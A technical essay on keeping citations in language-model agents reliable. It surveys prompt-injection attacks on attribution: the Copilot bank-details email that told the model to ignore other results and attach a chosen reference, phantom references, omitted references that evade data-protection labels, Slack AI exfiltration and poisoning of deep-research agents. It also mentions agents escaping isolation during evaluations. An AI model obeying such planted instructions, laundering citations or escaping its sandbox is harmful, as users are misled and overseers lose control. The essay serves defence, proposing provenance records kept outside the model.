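# Keeping source attribution reliable in language model agents under manipulation

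## What an agent's citation should prove

Source attribution connects a statement made by a language model agent to the material it came from. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent runs such a model in a loop with tools such as a web search, a database query, a mailbox or a file reader. When the agent reports that an invoice is due on Friday and adds a numbered link, the user takes the link as evidence of where the date came from.

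*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. The *context* is all the text the model receives at one step. The *runtime*, which Bolin calls the "harness", is the ordinary program that builds the context, calls the tools and displays the answer.

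Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler arrangement. A search component finds relevant passages, the program puts them into the context, and the model answers from them, often with citations in the text. Most measurements of citation quality come from RAG systems. They are relevant to agents too, because an agent finishes in much the same way, by writing an answer from a context full of retrieved text.

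Some of that text may come from an attacker. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in retrieved data as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, because a model only predicts the next token from everything before it. An attack can also work without an instruction. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that keep working across many queries, describes plans that follow the user's intended steps exactly but use an attacker's bank account number for the payment. Planted text can also pose as trusted metadata, such as an author's name or a tool result. *Agent Data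 Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection.

### The citation marker is generated text

OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the common design for citations. Each retrieved item has an identifier, such as "turn0file1". The developer prompts the model to write that identifier, between special marker characters, after the sentence the item supports. Code then finds the markers in the finished text, looks up the identifiers and turns them into links.

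The suggested prompt tells the model not to invent identifiers. Code can enforce that rule by rejecting any identifier it never issued, but the same check accepts a real identifier that belongs to the wrong document. The model generates citation markers the same way it generates the surrounding prose, and sometimes this is visible. In a forum post, *Unexpected citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*, a developer working with GPT-5 reports that raw markers appeared at the end of answers and that instructions to omit them worked only some of the time.

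Anything that influences the text can therefore influence the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, cites documents when answering one-fact questions such as the capital of Uganda. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to find which parts of the network make the model favor an opening bracket over a full stop. The decision to cite is this preference between two tokens. Much of it depended on a shallow match, whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The network's state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the responsible components by a factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, so citing and answering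 are at least partly separable. The result covers one model and very short questions, and larger models may work differently.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also separated a model's citation from its answer, by changing the text the model was given. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Planted words drew the citation to the altered text in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. Three search agents, which other groups had trained from the same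 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers, showed no clear improvement, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) had introduced the test in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They used a larger model, Command R+, and found rates of up to 57%, counting only answers that repeated the original statement. Neither group simulated an attacker. The planted words came from the model's own earlier answer. An outsider would have to guess them, which would not be very hard for a question with one obvious answer sentence.

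### A supplier's bank details

An invented example makes the stakes easier to see. An employee asks an agent which bank account the company should use to pay a certain supplier. The agent reads three items:

- S1 is the supplier's entry in the company's accounts database. It gives an account ending in 4417.
- S2 is the signed contract with the supplier, which gives the same account.
- S3 is an incoming email that an attacker wrote in the name of the supplier's finance office. It announces a new account ending in 9052.

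A good answer gives 4417, cites S1 or S2, and mentions that an email from outside the company gave a different number.

S3 combines fields set by different parties. Choi and colleagues point out that the mail service sets the sender field of an email record, while the attacker controls the subject and body. If the mail service is honest, as they assume, the sender field is usable evidence of origin, but a signature at the end of the message is not.

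### Four properties

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may have taken this from a retrieved document, or it may have learned it in training and attached a document that happens to agree. The output is identical in both cases, but the citation is faithful only in the first.

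The definition assumes that the document's identity is known and ignores what else the model read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in agents, that research on attribution usually treats each source as given. That is unsafe when an attacker may be among the sources, so a citation has to establish authentic origin, completeness, support and influence. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

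*Authentic origin* means that the record names where the item really came from. Suppose faulty code reads the origin of S3 from a line in the email's body and files S3 under "accounts database". The agent answers 9052 and cites that record. The log lists all three items, the cited text contains the number, and the agent would have answered 4417 without S3. Only the recorded origin is false, so the employee doesn't see the one detail that could have warned them.

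*Completeness* means that the record lists every item the model read, including any the answer does not cite. Suppose the agent answers 9052 again and correctly cites S3 as an email from an outside address, but the log contains only S3. Everything on the screen is accurate, yet the employee has no way to learn that the database and the contract were also in the context and gave another number.

A citation has *support* if the cited passage contains evidence for the claim. Suppose the agent writes that the accounts department has approved the change to 9052, and cites S3. S3 is an email that asks for the change but contains nothing about an approval. The citation lacks support, even though the log is complete, S3 is listed under its true origin, and the agent would not have written the sentence without S3.

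*Influence* is how much the answer would change if a given source were absent from the context. The agent answers 4417 and cites the contract, which does give that number, but the model copied it from the database. Deleting the contract would not change the answer. The employee is paying into the right account but is mistaken about which source the answer came from, which matters if they trust a signed contract more than a database entry that any clerk can edit. The definition also has a problem when sources agree. Deleting S1 alone might not change the answer either, since S2 repeats the number, so a test that removes one source at a time can find that neither has any influence.

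An answer can have all four properties and still be false, if the accounts database is out of date.

The properties also require different evidence. Wang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's record by how they arose. The runtime logs some links as events happen, a model or a person infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest about itself. They class a generated citation as a declared link, the kind they rate weakest. Under their scheme, a runtime can log which items entered the context, which covers completeness and, if the tools report honestly, much of authentic origin. Support is never directly observable, because someone has to compare two texts and judge. Testing influence usually takes an experiment, such as running the step again without the source. Neither support nor influence establishes the other. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an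 action while supporting nothing.

### Keeping the facts about origin outside the model

If text in the context can steer whatever the model writes, the facts about origin have to be recorded somewhere other than the model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues more generally that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats any process it runs, and enforce security in the code around it. Attackers have repeatedly found ways past defences that rely on the model itself to resist manipulation. The proposal relies mainly on two older ideas from computer security. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and designers try to keep it small. Complete mediation means that every request from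 the untrusted side passes through a check it cannot bypass.

The paper deals with actions such as opening files and sending data over a network. Applied to attribution, its principle is that code the model cannot alter holds the facts about origin, and the model may only refer to them. When S3 arrives, the runtime writes a *provenance record* with the item's origin, the time, the tool that fetched it and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes). It keeps the record in a *provenance store*, which the model cannot write to. The model sees the email's text next to a *source handle*, a short identifier with no meaning of its own. To cite the email, the model writes the handle, and the runtime takes the name, date and link from the record.

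A successful injection can still make the model attach the contract's handle to the attacker's number or leave out a citation. It cannot produce a link to a source the agent never received, or make the link to S3 read "accounts database". The model can still write "according to the accounts database" in its prose, so users need to be able to tell the runtime's links from the model's wording.

The store must also be protected from the agent itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted code. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

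*PROV-DM* (2013), a provenance data model from the web standards body W3C, already provides a standard vocabulary for such records. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, so the term covers people, companies and all kinds of software, not just AI agents. In the example, S3 is an entity, and fetching it is an activity. The model's last step is another activity, which used S1, S2 and S3 and generated the answer. W3C cautions that use does not establish derivation, because a painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas. A log of use can therefore show completeness without showing which sources influenced the answer.

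### From arrival to display

The table follows an item such as S3 through an agent built on this principle.

| Stage | What happens | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A tool fetches the item | The code that connects to the source, and fields the source system sets itself | The content, including anything in it about its own author |
| Recording | The runtime writes a provenance record | The runtime and the provenance store | Names, dates and titles inside the content |
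| Building the context | The runtime adds a handle and shows the item to the model | The link between handle and record | The model's grasp of where one item ends and the next begins |
| Model steps | The model reads, calls tools, summarises and drafts | Source labels, which the runtime copies from data to whatever derives from it | Everything the model writes, including its stated reasons |
| Citation | The runtime resolves handles to records | The lookup | The model's choice of handle |
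| Checking | A checker compares the claim with the cited passage and estimates influence | The stored copy of the passage | The model's assurance that the passage fits |
| Display | The runtime draws the links and the source list | The interface code | Source names in the model's prose |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally excludes tools and their outputs from the trusted base, but includes any tool component that enforcement depends on. For attribution, that means the part of the mail tool that reports the sender. If that part is wrong, every later stage passes on a false origin, even if it works correctly.

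The model steps are the hardest to secure. The model takes in a database entry, a contract and an email as separate items and combines them into one text, with no reliable record of which items influenced which words. Source labels let the runtime mark the whole output as possibly derived from S3, which is safe but coarse. Checking the output afterwards can narrow this down, but the checker is often a language model too, and it has to read the attacker's email, which could manipulate it as well.

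## How attribution is attacked, and what has been shown on real products

An attacker can corrupt an agent's citations by placing text where the agent will read it. The amount of damage depends on where the text enters. The threat model here covers five positions and assumes the attacker has no direct access to the model, the runtime or the provenance store.

### What each position allows

Someone who controls a web page controls its text, its title and any information on it about the author. They can also rewrite the page after the agent has read it. They can't change the address that the runtime fetched, so an accurate record still points to the right site, though on a forum or wiki the site is not the author. They also depend on a search engine to lead the agent to the page. The product may limit the attack further. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) reports that Microsoft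 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could at the time see only what the Bing search engine held about a page and could not open the page itself. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, and most of the public evidence on manipulated citations comes from its researchers.

An attacker can reach a chosen victim directly by email. Zenity Labs found that a single email, chat message or calendar invitation was enough to attack Copilot. The victim didn't have to open it, because Copilot read the mailbox when the user asked a question. The attacker needed a rough idea of that question, which Zenity considered easy to guess because Microsoft offered ready-made prompts, such as one for summarising email. The attacker can't alter the company's genuine records or, if the mail service is trustworthy, the sender field. But the sender field only helps if the system uses it.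 *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) used a real and a fake colleague with the same name to show that Copilot read external and internal messages together without distinguishing them.

Attackers can make false content look trustworthy by putting it in a shared file or a comment. If someone saves the forged letter about the supplier's new account in the company's shared folder, the runtime correctly records the folder as the origin, and the new account number looks internal. The attacker needs either permission to write to the folder or an employee who uploads the file for them, and can't edit files without write permission.

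A tool server is a program that answers the agent's tool calls, and another company often runs it. Its operator controls all of its output, including fields such as sender and date that the runtime would otherwise accept as facts. No other outside position lets an attacker put a false origin directly into the record. The operator can't change what other tools return, as long as the runtime itself records which tool each item came from. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, recommends validating tool output outside the agent. Such checks catch malformed data and some planted instructions, but not a correctly formatted false statement about who wrote a document.

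An attacker who has taken over a user's account can type requests directly and read the answers. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test by the security company in which one compromised employee account with an AI assistant led to the takeover of the chief executive's account and a fraudulent transfer of $250,000. The test did not concern citations. MITRE records a related attack in which researchers at Lumia took login tokens from the memory of the Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT desktop applications. The tokens would let an attacker impersonate the user and change the conversation history to hide the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack crossed no security boundary.

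An account thief should be able to read only the files that the user can read, but *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that carefully worded prompts got Copilot to relay information that the user had no permission to view. A thief still can't alter provenance records if the company keeps them where the account has no write access.

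These positions overlap. An agent that follows instructions in an email acts with the user's permissions, so the sender can gain much of the access an account thief has. Zenity calls this remote Copilot execution, by analogy with remote code execution, in which an outsider runs their own program on someone else's computer.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks for a supplier's bank account, and the agent answers with the attacker's number, 9052. The citation can then mislead in four ways.

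- *Omission* leaves out a source that shaped the answer. The agent gives 9052 and never mentions the forged email.
- *Substitution* names a real source in place of the one the claim came from. The agent gives 9052 and cites the signed contract. When planted text brings this about, it is citation laundering.
- *Fabrication* names a source that the agent never received, such as a letter from the supplier's bank.
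- *Correct citation of planted content* names the attacker's own text accurately. The agent gives 9052 and links to the forged email.

One answer can fail in several ways at once. For example, an agent that cites the contract as the source for 9052 has usually also left out the email.

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Technique AML.T0067, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, covers manipulation of the parts of an answer that make it look trustworthy, including links, suggested follow-up actions, document metadata and citations. Its sub-technique AML.T0067.000, *Citations*, lists three variants: a wrong citation (substitution), a made-up citation (fabrication), and a correct citation of data that the adversary provided (planted content).

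The last of these variants is ambiguous. Zenity helped MITRE write the entry, and Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the variant as the right citation for the wrong data. That phrase also fits citing a genuine company file for an attacker's number, which is substitution. As a defence, comparing the number with the cited source exposes a substitution but misses an accurate link to the attacker's email, because the email does contain the number.

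MITRE's variants do not include omission. Omission fits the parent technique when the attacker wants to hide a source from the user, because MITRE's description includes evading detection by users. It fits less well when the attacker is the user and wants to hide the source from the company's security staff.

Two neighbouring ATLAS entries describe related attacks. In one, an attacker writes content so that a likely query will retrieve it. A correct citation may make such content more convincing. In the other, attackers find out which web addresses or software packages models tend to invent, then register them. A fabricated link then leads to a real page that the attacker controls.

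### How Copilot's references worked

Zenity demonstrated its attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat security conference on 8 August 2024. Three days later, Zenity Labs published a post by Tamir Ishay Sharbat and Gal Malka explaining the mechanism behind the attacks.

Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* starts with the network traffic between the Copilot application and Microsoft's servers. Each message carried the text shown to the user and a hidden version of it. Where the user saw a named reference, the hidden version had only a short marker containing a number, which was a position in the list of sources Copilot had processed for that question.

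The researchers then wrote requests that used this marker. Copilot had retrieved several sources for a question but cited only one, and they got it to print others it would otherwise have omitted. These are the phantom references of the title, real sources attached to an answer they did not contribute to. The researchers could only get Copilot to cite items already in its context. According to the post, the trick works for files, emails and websites.

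A numbered list outside the model therefore prevented fabrication but not substitution. The researchers were manipulating their own sessions, so nobody was deceived. To use phantom references in an attack, someone has to get the same request into another person's session, as the email did at Black Hat.

### The changed bank details

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and a former security architect at Microsoft, presented the demonstrations. In his slides, he described references as an obstacle to the attacker, because a user who sees a strange email in the source list may become suspicious. The team therefore needed to control the references as well as the answer.

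According to MITRE's ATLAS case study of the attack, the email contained instructions for Copilot and a passage about a supplier's bank details that included the attacker's account. The passage made Copilot's search likely to return the email when an employee asked about that supplier. The instructions were to treat the passage as a retrieved document, ignore the other results and attach a particular reference marker.

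Two features of Copilot made this possible. Bargury found that search results entered the prompt as ordinary text, so part of an email could pass for a search result. He also found that the model handled reference numbers without seeing the details behind them. Those details, including the file names the user would see next to the numbers, went separately to the user's application.

The attacker's account number then appeared with references to genuine files. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes this as manipulated banking information that kept the original file references to look trustworthy. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports Bargury's point that the reference still led to valid information the victim had created. The published accounts don't explain how a marker in an email came to show a genuine file,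 but its number probably matched that file's position in Copilot's list.

Lazzaro describes a simpler version, in which Copilot finds the attacker's email and presents it as a trusted source for the bank details. Copilot would be correctly citing planted content, and the attacker would not need to control the references.

Another demonstration on the same slides weakens the limit found in the phantom references post. The email contained instructions to search Bing for the attacker's website, hide the results, and print a phrase naming a Microsoft administration page, followed by a reference marker. The search added the attacker's site to the available sources, so the reference could lead the user to it. Restricting references to retrieved items gives less protection when planted text can also determine what the agent retrieves.

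The demonstrations show that the attacks could work, but not how often. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, not an incident, and rates the citation sub-technique "Demonstrated", while it rates some other techniques "Realized".

### Answers without references

In another Copilot demonstration, the attacker was the user writing the prompts. Windows Central's *A former security architect demonstrates 15 different ways to break Copilot* reports that an attacker could prompt Copilot to omit references to the files it had used, which bypassed Microsoft's data protection. Zenity lists the demonstration among those that begin with a compromised account.

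References in Copilot mattered for data protection because they carried sensitivity labels. According to Zenity Labs, when Copilot referenced a file that a company had labeled confidential, the label appeared in the chat, entered the audit log and could trigger software that blocks leaks. If Copilot used the file without referencing it, the answer carried no label. Zenity described this access as leaving no trace.

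The security control was weak because it depended on a marker that the model could be manipulated into omitting. To avoid this, the runtime can copy the source labels from everything the model read onto its answer, though this would also mark many answers that contain nothing confidential.

Omitting a source can also help an outsider, and may happen without an instruction to omit it. Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor described an attack in which a member of the victim's workspace posts a message in a public channel. The victim later asks Slack AI for an API key (a password that one program uses with another) they had saved in a private channel. Slack AI retrieves both messages and produces a link that sends the key to the attacker if the victim clicks it.

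The answer cited only the victim's private channel. PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* points out that this broke the product's rule that it should cite every message that contributes to an answer. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results, which made the attack very hard to trace.

In a second test, a phishing attack, Slack AI did cite the attacker's message. PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Slack AI* concludes that citation behaviour seemed "fairly stochastic". MITRE's example of the attack text for this case does not mention citations. An attacker may therefore benefit from a missing citation without having planned it, because the model's citations are unreliable. Two tests are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

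Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor's post, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. On 14 August, Slack had begun including files in Slack AI's answers, though administrators could restrict this. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need a Slack account, because an employee could upload a file containing the planted text.

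### Microsoft's response and later cases

In 2024 Microsoft said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems, and pointed customers to its security products. Its head of AI incident detection told *Wired* the company was working with Bargury on the vulnerabilities. Zenity Labs called the cooperation very positive, but had counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, none of which stopped the attack as of 11 August 2024.

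Bargury estimated that if Microsoft blocked the wording he had used, finding a replacement would take minutes on average and a few hours at most. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but such defences have also performed poorly elsewhere. Microsoft has since written that it has added mitigations against prompt injection to Copilot and continues to deploy more. None of these statements describes a change to the way references work, so it is unclear whether Microsoft fixed that mechanism or only made it harder for attackers to reach.

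Prompt injection against the business version of Copilot was still possible in 2026. Windows Central's *A critical Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* describes SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis discovered. A specially written link made Copilot search the user's email and leak the results through an image address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, patched it and said that nobody had exploited it. SearchLeak stole data and did not alter citations, but it used the same kind of weakness as the bank details attack.

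Microsoft has found companies manipulating AI assistants' treatment of sources by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one sends the assistant an instruction to store in its memory that the company is a trusted source or should be recommended first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

A later answer could cite such a company accurately. The user would see a real page that supports the claim, with no sign that a stored instruction had led the model to favour that company over its competitors. A complete record of what the model read would have to include the memory entry and the web page used to plant it.

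### Where each failure has to be stopped

The table is organized by the stages an item passes through between arrival and display. It separates fabrication by the model from fabrication by a tool server, because a source that a tool server invents still receives a valid handle.

| Failure | Attacker's position | Violated property | Stage that must stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Web page, email, shared file, tool server or the user's own account | Completeness, if the cited sources are the only ones on record | Recording, by logging every item before the model reads it, and display, by listing uncited items too |
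| Substitution | Any position that can put text into the context | Support if the cited source lacks the claim, otherwise influence | Checking, by comparing the claim with the cited passage and testing whether that source mattered |
| Fabrication by the model | Any position that can put text into the context | Authentic origin | Citation, by rejecting handles the runtime never issued, and display, by separating real links from names in the prose |
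| Fabrication by a tool | Tool server | Authentic origin | Arrival, by accepting origin fields only from tools that the operator trusts |
| Correct citation of planted content | Web page, email, shared file or tool server | None of the four, if the record gives the true origin | Recording, by noting who controlled the content, and display, by showing this to the user |

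## Recording the source of each item when it arrives

The best time to establish an item's source is when it arrives. The runtime has just made the connection, so it has the name of the tool it called, the login it used and the address it reached. A few steps later, the model has mixed the item with others, and the owner of a web page may have rewritten the page. The runtime therefore writes the provenance record before passing the item to the model.

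### From tool call to record

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system called NABAOS, in which the runtime writes a signed receipt after each tool call and then passes the output to the model with the receipt's identifier. Signing requires a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

NABAOS receipts contain a hash of the tool's output. A fuller procedure keeps the output as well:

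1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime records the tool and its arguments.
2. The runtime makes the call under a particular account, follows any redirects and notes the address where it ended up.
3. It saves the returned bytes exactly as they came, before any other program cleans or shortens them.
4. It computes a hash of those bytes.
5. It checks any signature on the content and writes the provenance record.
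6. It extracts the text for the model, gives that text its own record with the first one as its parent, and adds the text to the context.

If the runtime can't save an item's bytes or write its record, it should withhold the item from the model. Otherwise an attacker could send a file too large to store, and the model would read its text with no record of it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, marks a step as incomplete when it reaches a limit on what it can log for that step.

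The procedure applies to anything else that enters the context from outside, including uploaded files, stored memories and error messages. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a software package for agents that use tools, uses receipts to record whether the tool ran, whether it succeeded and any error code. Failed calls need records too, because the tool's operator writes the error message, which can contain planted text like any other result.

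SHA-256, the hash function in both receipt designs, turns data of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. No one knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If an attacker rewrites a page after the agent has read it, the new version has a different hash, and the stored copy preserves the version the agent read. K-Dense BYOK uses hashes to track changes to files, and flags any citation that the agent wrote before the file's latest version. Storing only the hash takes less space and exposes less private text, but the hash can then only confirm a copy that someone else still has.

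Tool arguments need a fixed format before hashing, because two programs may write the same fields in different orders and get different hashes. Epistemic Guard sorts the fields and rejects special number values that programs write in different ways.

### The record for the supplier's email

Below is a possible record for S3, the forged email in the supplier example. All values are invented.

| Field | Value for S3 | Established by |
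|---|---|---|
| Parent record | The mailbox search that returned this email | Runtime |
| Tool and arguments | Mail search for the supplier's name and "bank account" | Runtime |
| Address | Message 20418 in the employee's inbox; for a web page, the address after redirects | Runtime |
| Account used | The employee's own, with read access only | Runtime |
| Time of arrival | 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Runtime's clock |
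| Host | The company's mail service | The service's certificate |
| Author | finance@supplier-billing.example, outside the company | Mail service |
| Author check | Valid email signature from supplier-billing.example | Runtime |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the raw message, beginning 7c1e | Runtime |

The record should include the name of the account used to retrieve the item, because the same address can return different content to different users, but never the account's password or login token. The requested address is also worth keeping if it differs from the final one, because a link to a trusted site can redirect to an attacker's site. The sender of an email chooses the display name, so a name such as "Supplier Finance Office" should be stored with the content and not in the author field.

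The search and the email have separate records. Wang and colleagues recommend this because a tool call is an event and its output is a piece of evidence, although a simple log often puts both on one line. If the search returned several emails, each gets its own record with the search as its parent.

The last column shows how far the runtime can verify each field. Epistemic Guard builds a similar distinction into its signing keys. It sorts information into seven kinds, such as statements by the user and verified tool results, and derives separate keys for five of them. The other two, the model's prose and untrusted text from tools, have no keys, so the public interface provides no way to sign them. A receipt can therefore contain a signed hash of an email without implying that anything in the email can be trusted.

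Even a signed record can be wrong. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the payload, but not that the payload is true or includes every relevant fact. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified one agent's recording software to write false records, and the records' hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

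### How finely to record

A useful rule is to start a new record wherever a different person or organization controls the text. A web page by a single author needs one record. A discussion thread needs one for the page and one for each comment, with the page's record as the parent. An email needs separate records for its attachments, and ideally for any older messages quoted in it, since the sender can alter those.

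The example receipt in Tool Receipts is coarser, covering a whole email search with three results and including a short extract that names one sender. The employee could not tell from a citation to that receipt which of the three emails contained the account number. The signature covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Because the extract is unsigned, a program that needs the sender should read it from a stored copy of the output that matches the signed hash.

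Keeping a separate record for each comment can introduce errors, because the runtime has to find the boundaries between comments, and an attacker can format a comment so that half of it looks like a reply by someone else. The runtime can avoid most of these errors by getting the comments from the site as structured data, with one entry per comment. If it has only the finished page and can't split it reliably, a single record with the author marked "various" is better than separate records that name the wrong authors.

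### Who hosts a page and who wrote it

Many well-known sites publish text by strangers, so a correct address can mislead if the record has no separate field for the author. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much an attacker could gain from this. A deep-research agent runs many web searches on a question and writes a report with citations. The researchers attacked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. They asked each system 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

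For each system and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had come up most often in ordinary runs. Whenever that page came up again, a program between the agent and the search service added about 13 words to the search result. The added words recommended a product or business that doesn't exist. The researchers published nothing on the live web.

The chosen page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. In those runs, 60% to 100% of the reports cited the page and 38% to 51% mentioned the invented name. The results show that 38% to 51% is the mention rate in runs where the altered text reached the agent, although the paper's abstract calls it the citation rate. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the name.

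Longer pages gave little protection. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads from three targeted pages per topic, and the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. Reports still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the agents received that text. The researchers also asked Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements, after moderators of a supplements forum had reported real attacks of this kind. A nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

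The researchers couldn't intercept searches by OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, and they considered it unethical to plant false text on real sites, so they didn't attack these products and only counted their citations. User-written pages made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini evidently uses the kind of page the attack needs, though that doesn't show the attack would work on it. OpenAI's product may read more of these pages than it cites.

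In one report, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited the Reddit page where it had found the name. The citation was accurate, as a record of only the page's address would have been, but the reader also needed to know that a single anonymous commenter had written the recommendation. Co-STORM couldn't have shown this because it merges all the text from one address into a single string before the model reads it.

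Recording the author would not have been easy either. Reddit blocks simple page requests, so by default the three systems received only a search snippet of about 25 words. The runtime got the snippet from the search service, not from Reddit. An accurate record would list the search service as the host, the Reddit page as the address the service reported, and the author as unknown.

Without a record of who wrote each item, a defence can only filter by site or by the text itself. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-content platforms in Co-STORM, which cut the average number of pages it retrieved from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they argue that such scores mostly reflect the model's writing and barely reflect the loss of people's first-hand experience. Filtering by fluency had the opposite of the intended effect, because the planted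 text was more fluent than the genuine comments. With an author field, the runtime could apply a narrower rule, such as ignoring product recommendations from new accounts. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule, and attackers could get around this one by buying old accounts.

The same separation helps with the forged letter in the company's shared folder. The folder is the host, and the record also needs to include who uploaded the letter and, if known, where they got it.

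### What a signature on the content proves

Several existing systems can authenticate part of an item's origin. *TLS*, which secures web connections, authenticates the host. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes how the two sides exchange certificates, derive session keys, and use them to encrypt and authenticate the data. The runtime can then verify that the bytes came from a server with a valid certificate for the domain and that nobody altered them on the way. TLS doesn't identify who wrote the page. The runtime also can't prove to anyone else what the server sent, because it holds the same session keys as the server and could have made up the replies.

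*DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) authenticates the domain that sent an email. The domain's mail server signs the body and selected header lines, and the recipient checks the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that a server holding the domain's key signed the message, but not who wrote it. The signing domain can also differ from the one in the sender's address, so a companion standard called DMARC lets the recipient check whether they match. Domains sometimes replace their keys, so the runtime may be unable to verify an old message and have to rely on the result that the mail service recorded on delivery.

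In the example, S3 has a valid DKIM signature because the attacker registered supplier-billing.example and signed the email. This domain differs from the one in the supplier's address in the contract, which is a warning sign. If the attacker had broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the signature would be valid for the correct domain and the record would look normal.

A *signed document*, such as a PDF with a digital signature, contains its own signature, so the runtime can verify it wherever it is stored. The signature shows that the holder of a certificate signed those bytes, and the certificate names a person or organisation. The contract S2 has this protection only if the parties signed it digitally, because the runtime cannot verify a scan of an ink signature.

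*Content credentials* extend the idea to images, video, audio and text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with over 300 members, defines the format. Under the group's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera or editing program lists statements about a file, such as how it was made or changed, adds hashes that bind the list to the content, and signs the result. Trust in a credential depends on who signed it, and C2PA's list of approved certificate issuers covers hardware and software signers. A valid credential on a photo may therefore identify the camera's manufacturer but not who took the picture.

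Version 2.3 of the specification added credentials for plain text files in December 2025. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, hides the credential in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Many agents remove invisible characters because attackers also use them to hide instructions. The runtime should therefore check credentials on the raw bytes before cleaning the text.

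Most web pages, comments and office files that an agent reads have no signature from their author. The record should mark these "author not authenticated" and keep that label separate from a failed check. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that social media platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials when they resize or recompress files. But an attacker can also remove a signature that would expose them. Signatures therefore protect the user mainly where a rule requires them. For example, a company could refuse new bank details from any source it can't authenticate, but let the agent use unsigned pages to compare office chairs.

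### True origins and false statements

An item can be false even if its source is recorded perfectly. C2PA stresses that its credentials don't indicate whether the recorded information is true. Schlichtkrull points out in *Attacks by Content* (2025) that defences looking only for planted commands also miss false information.

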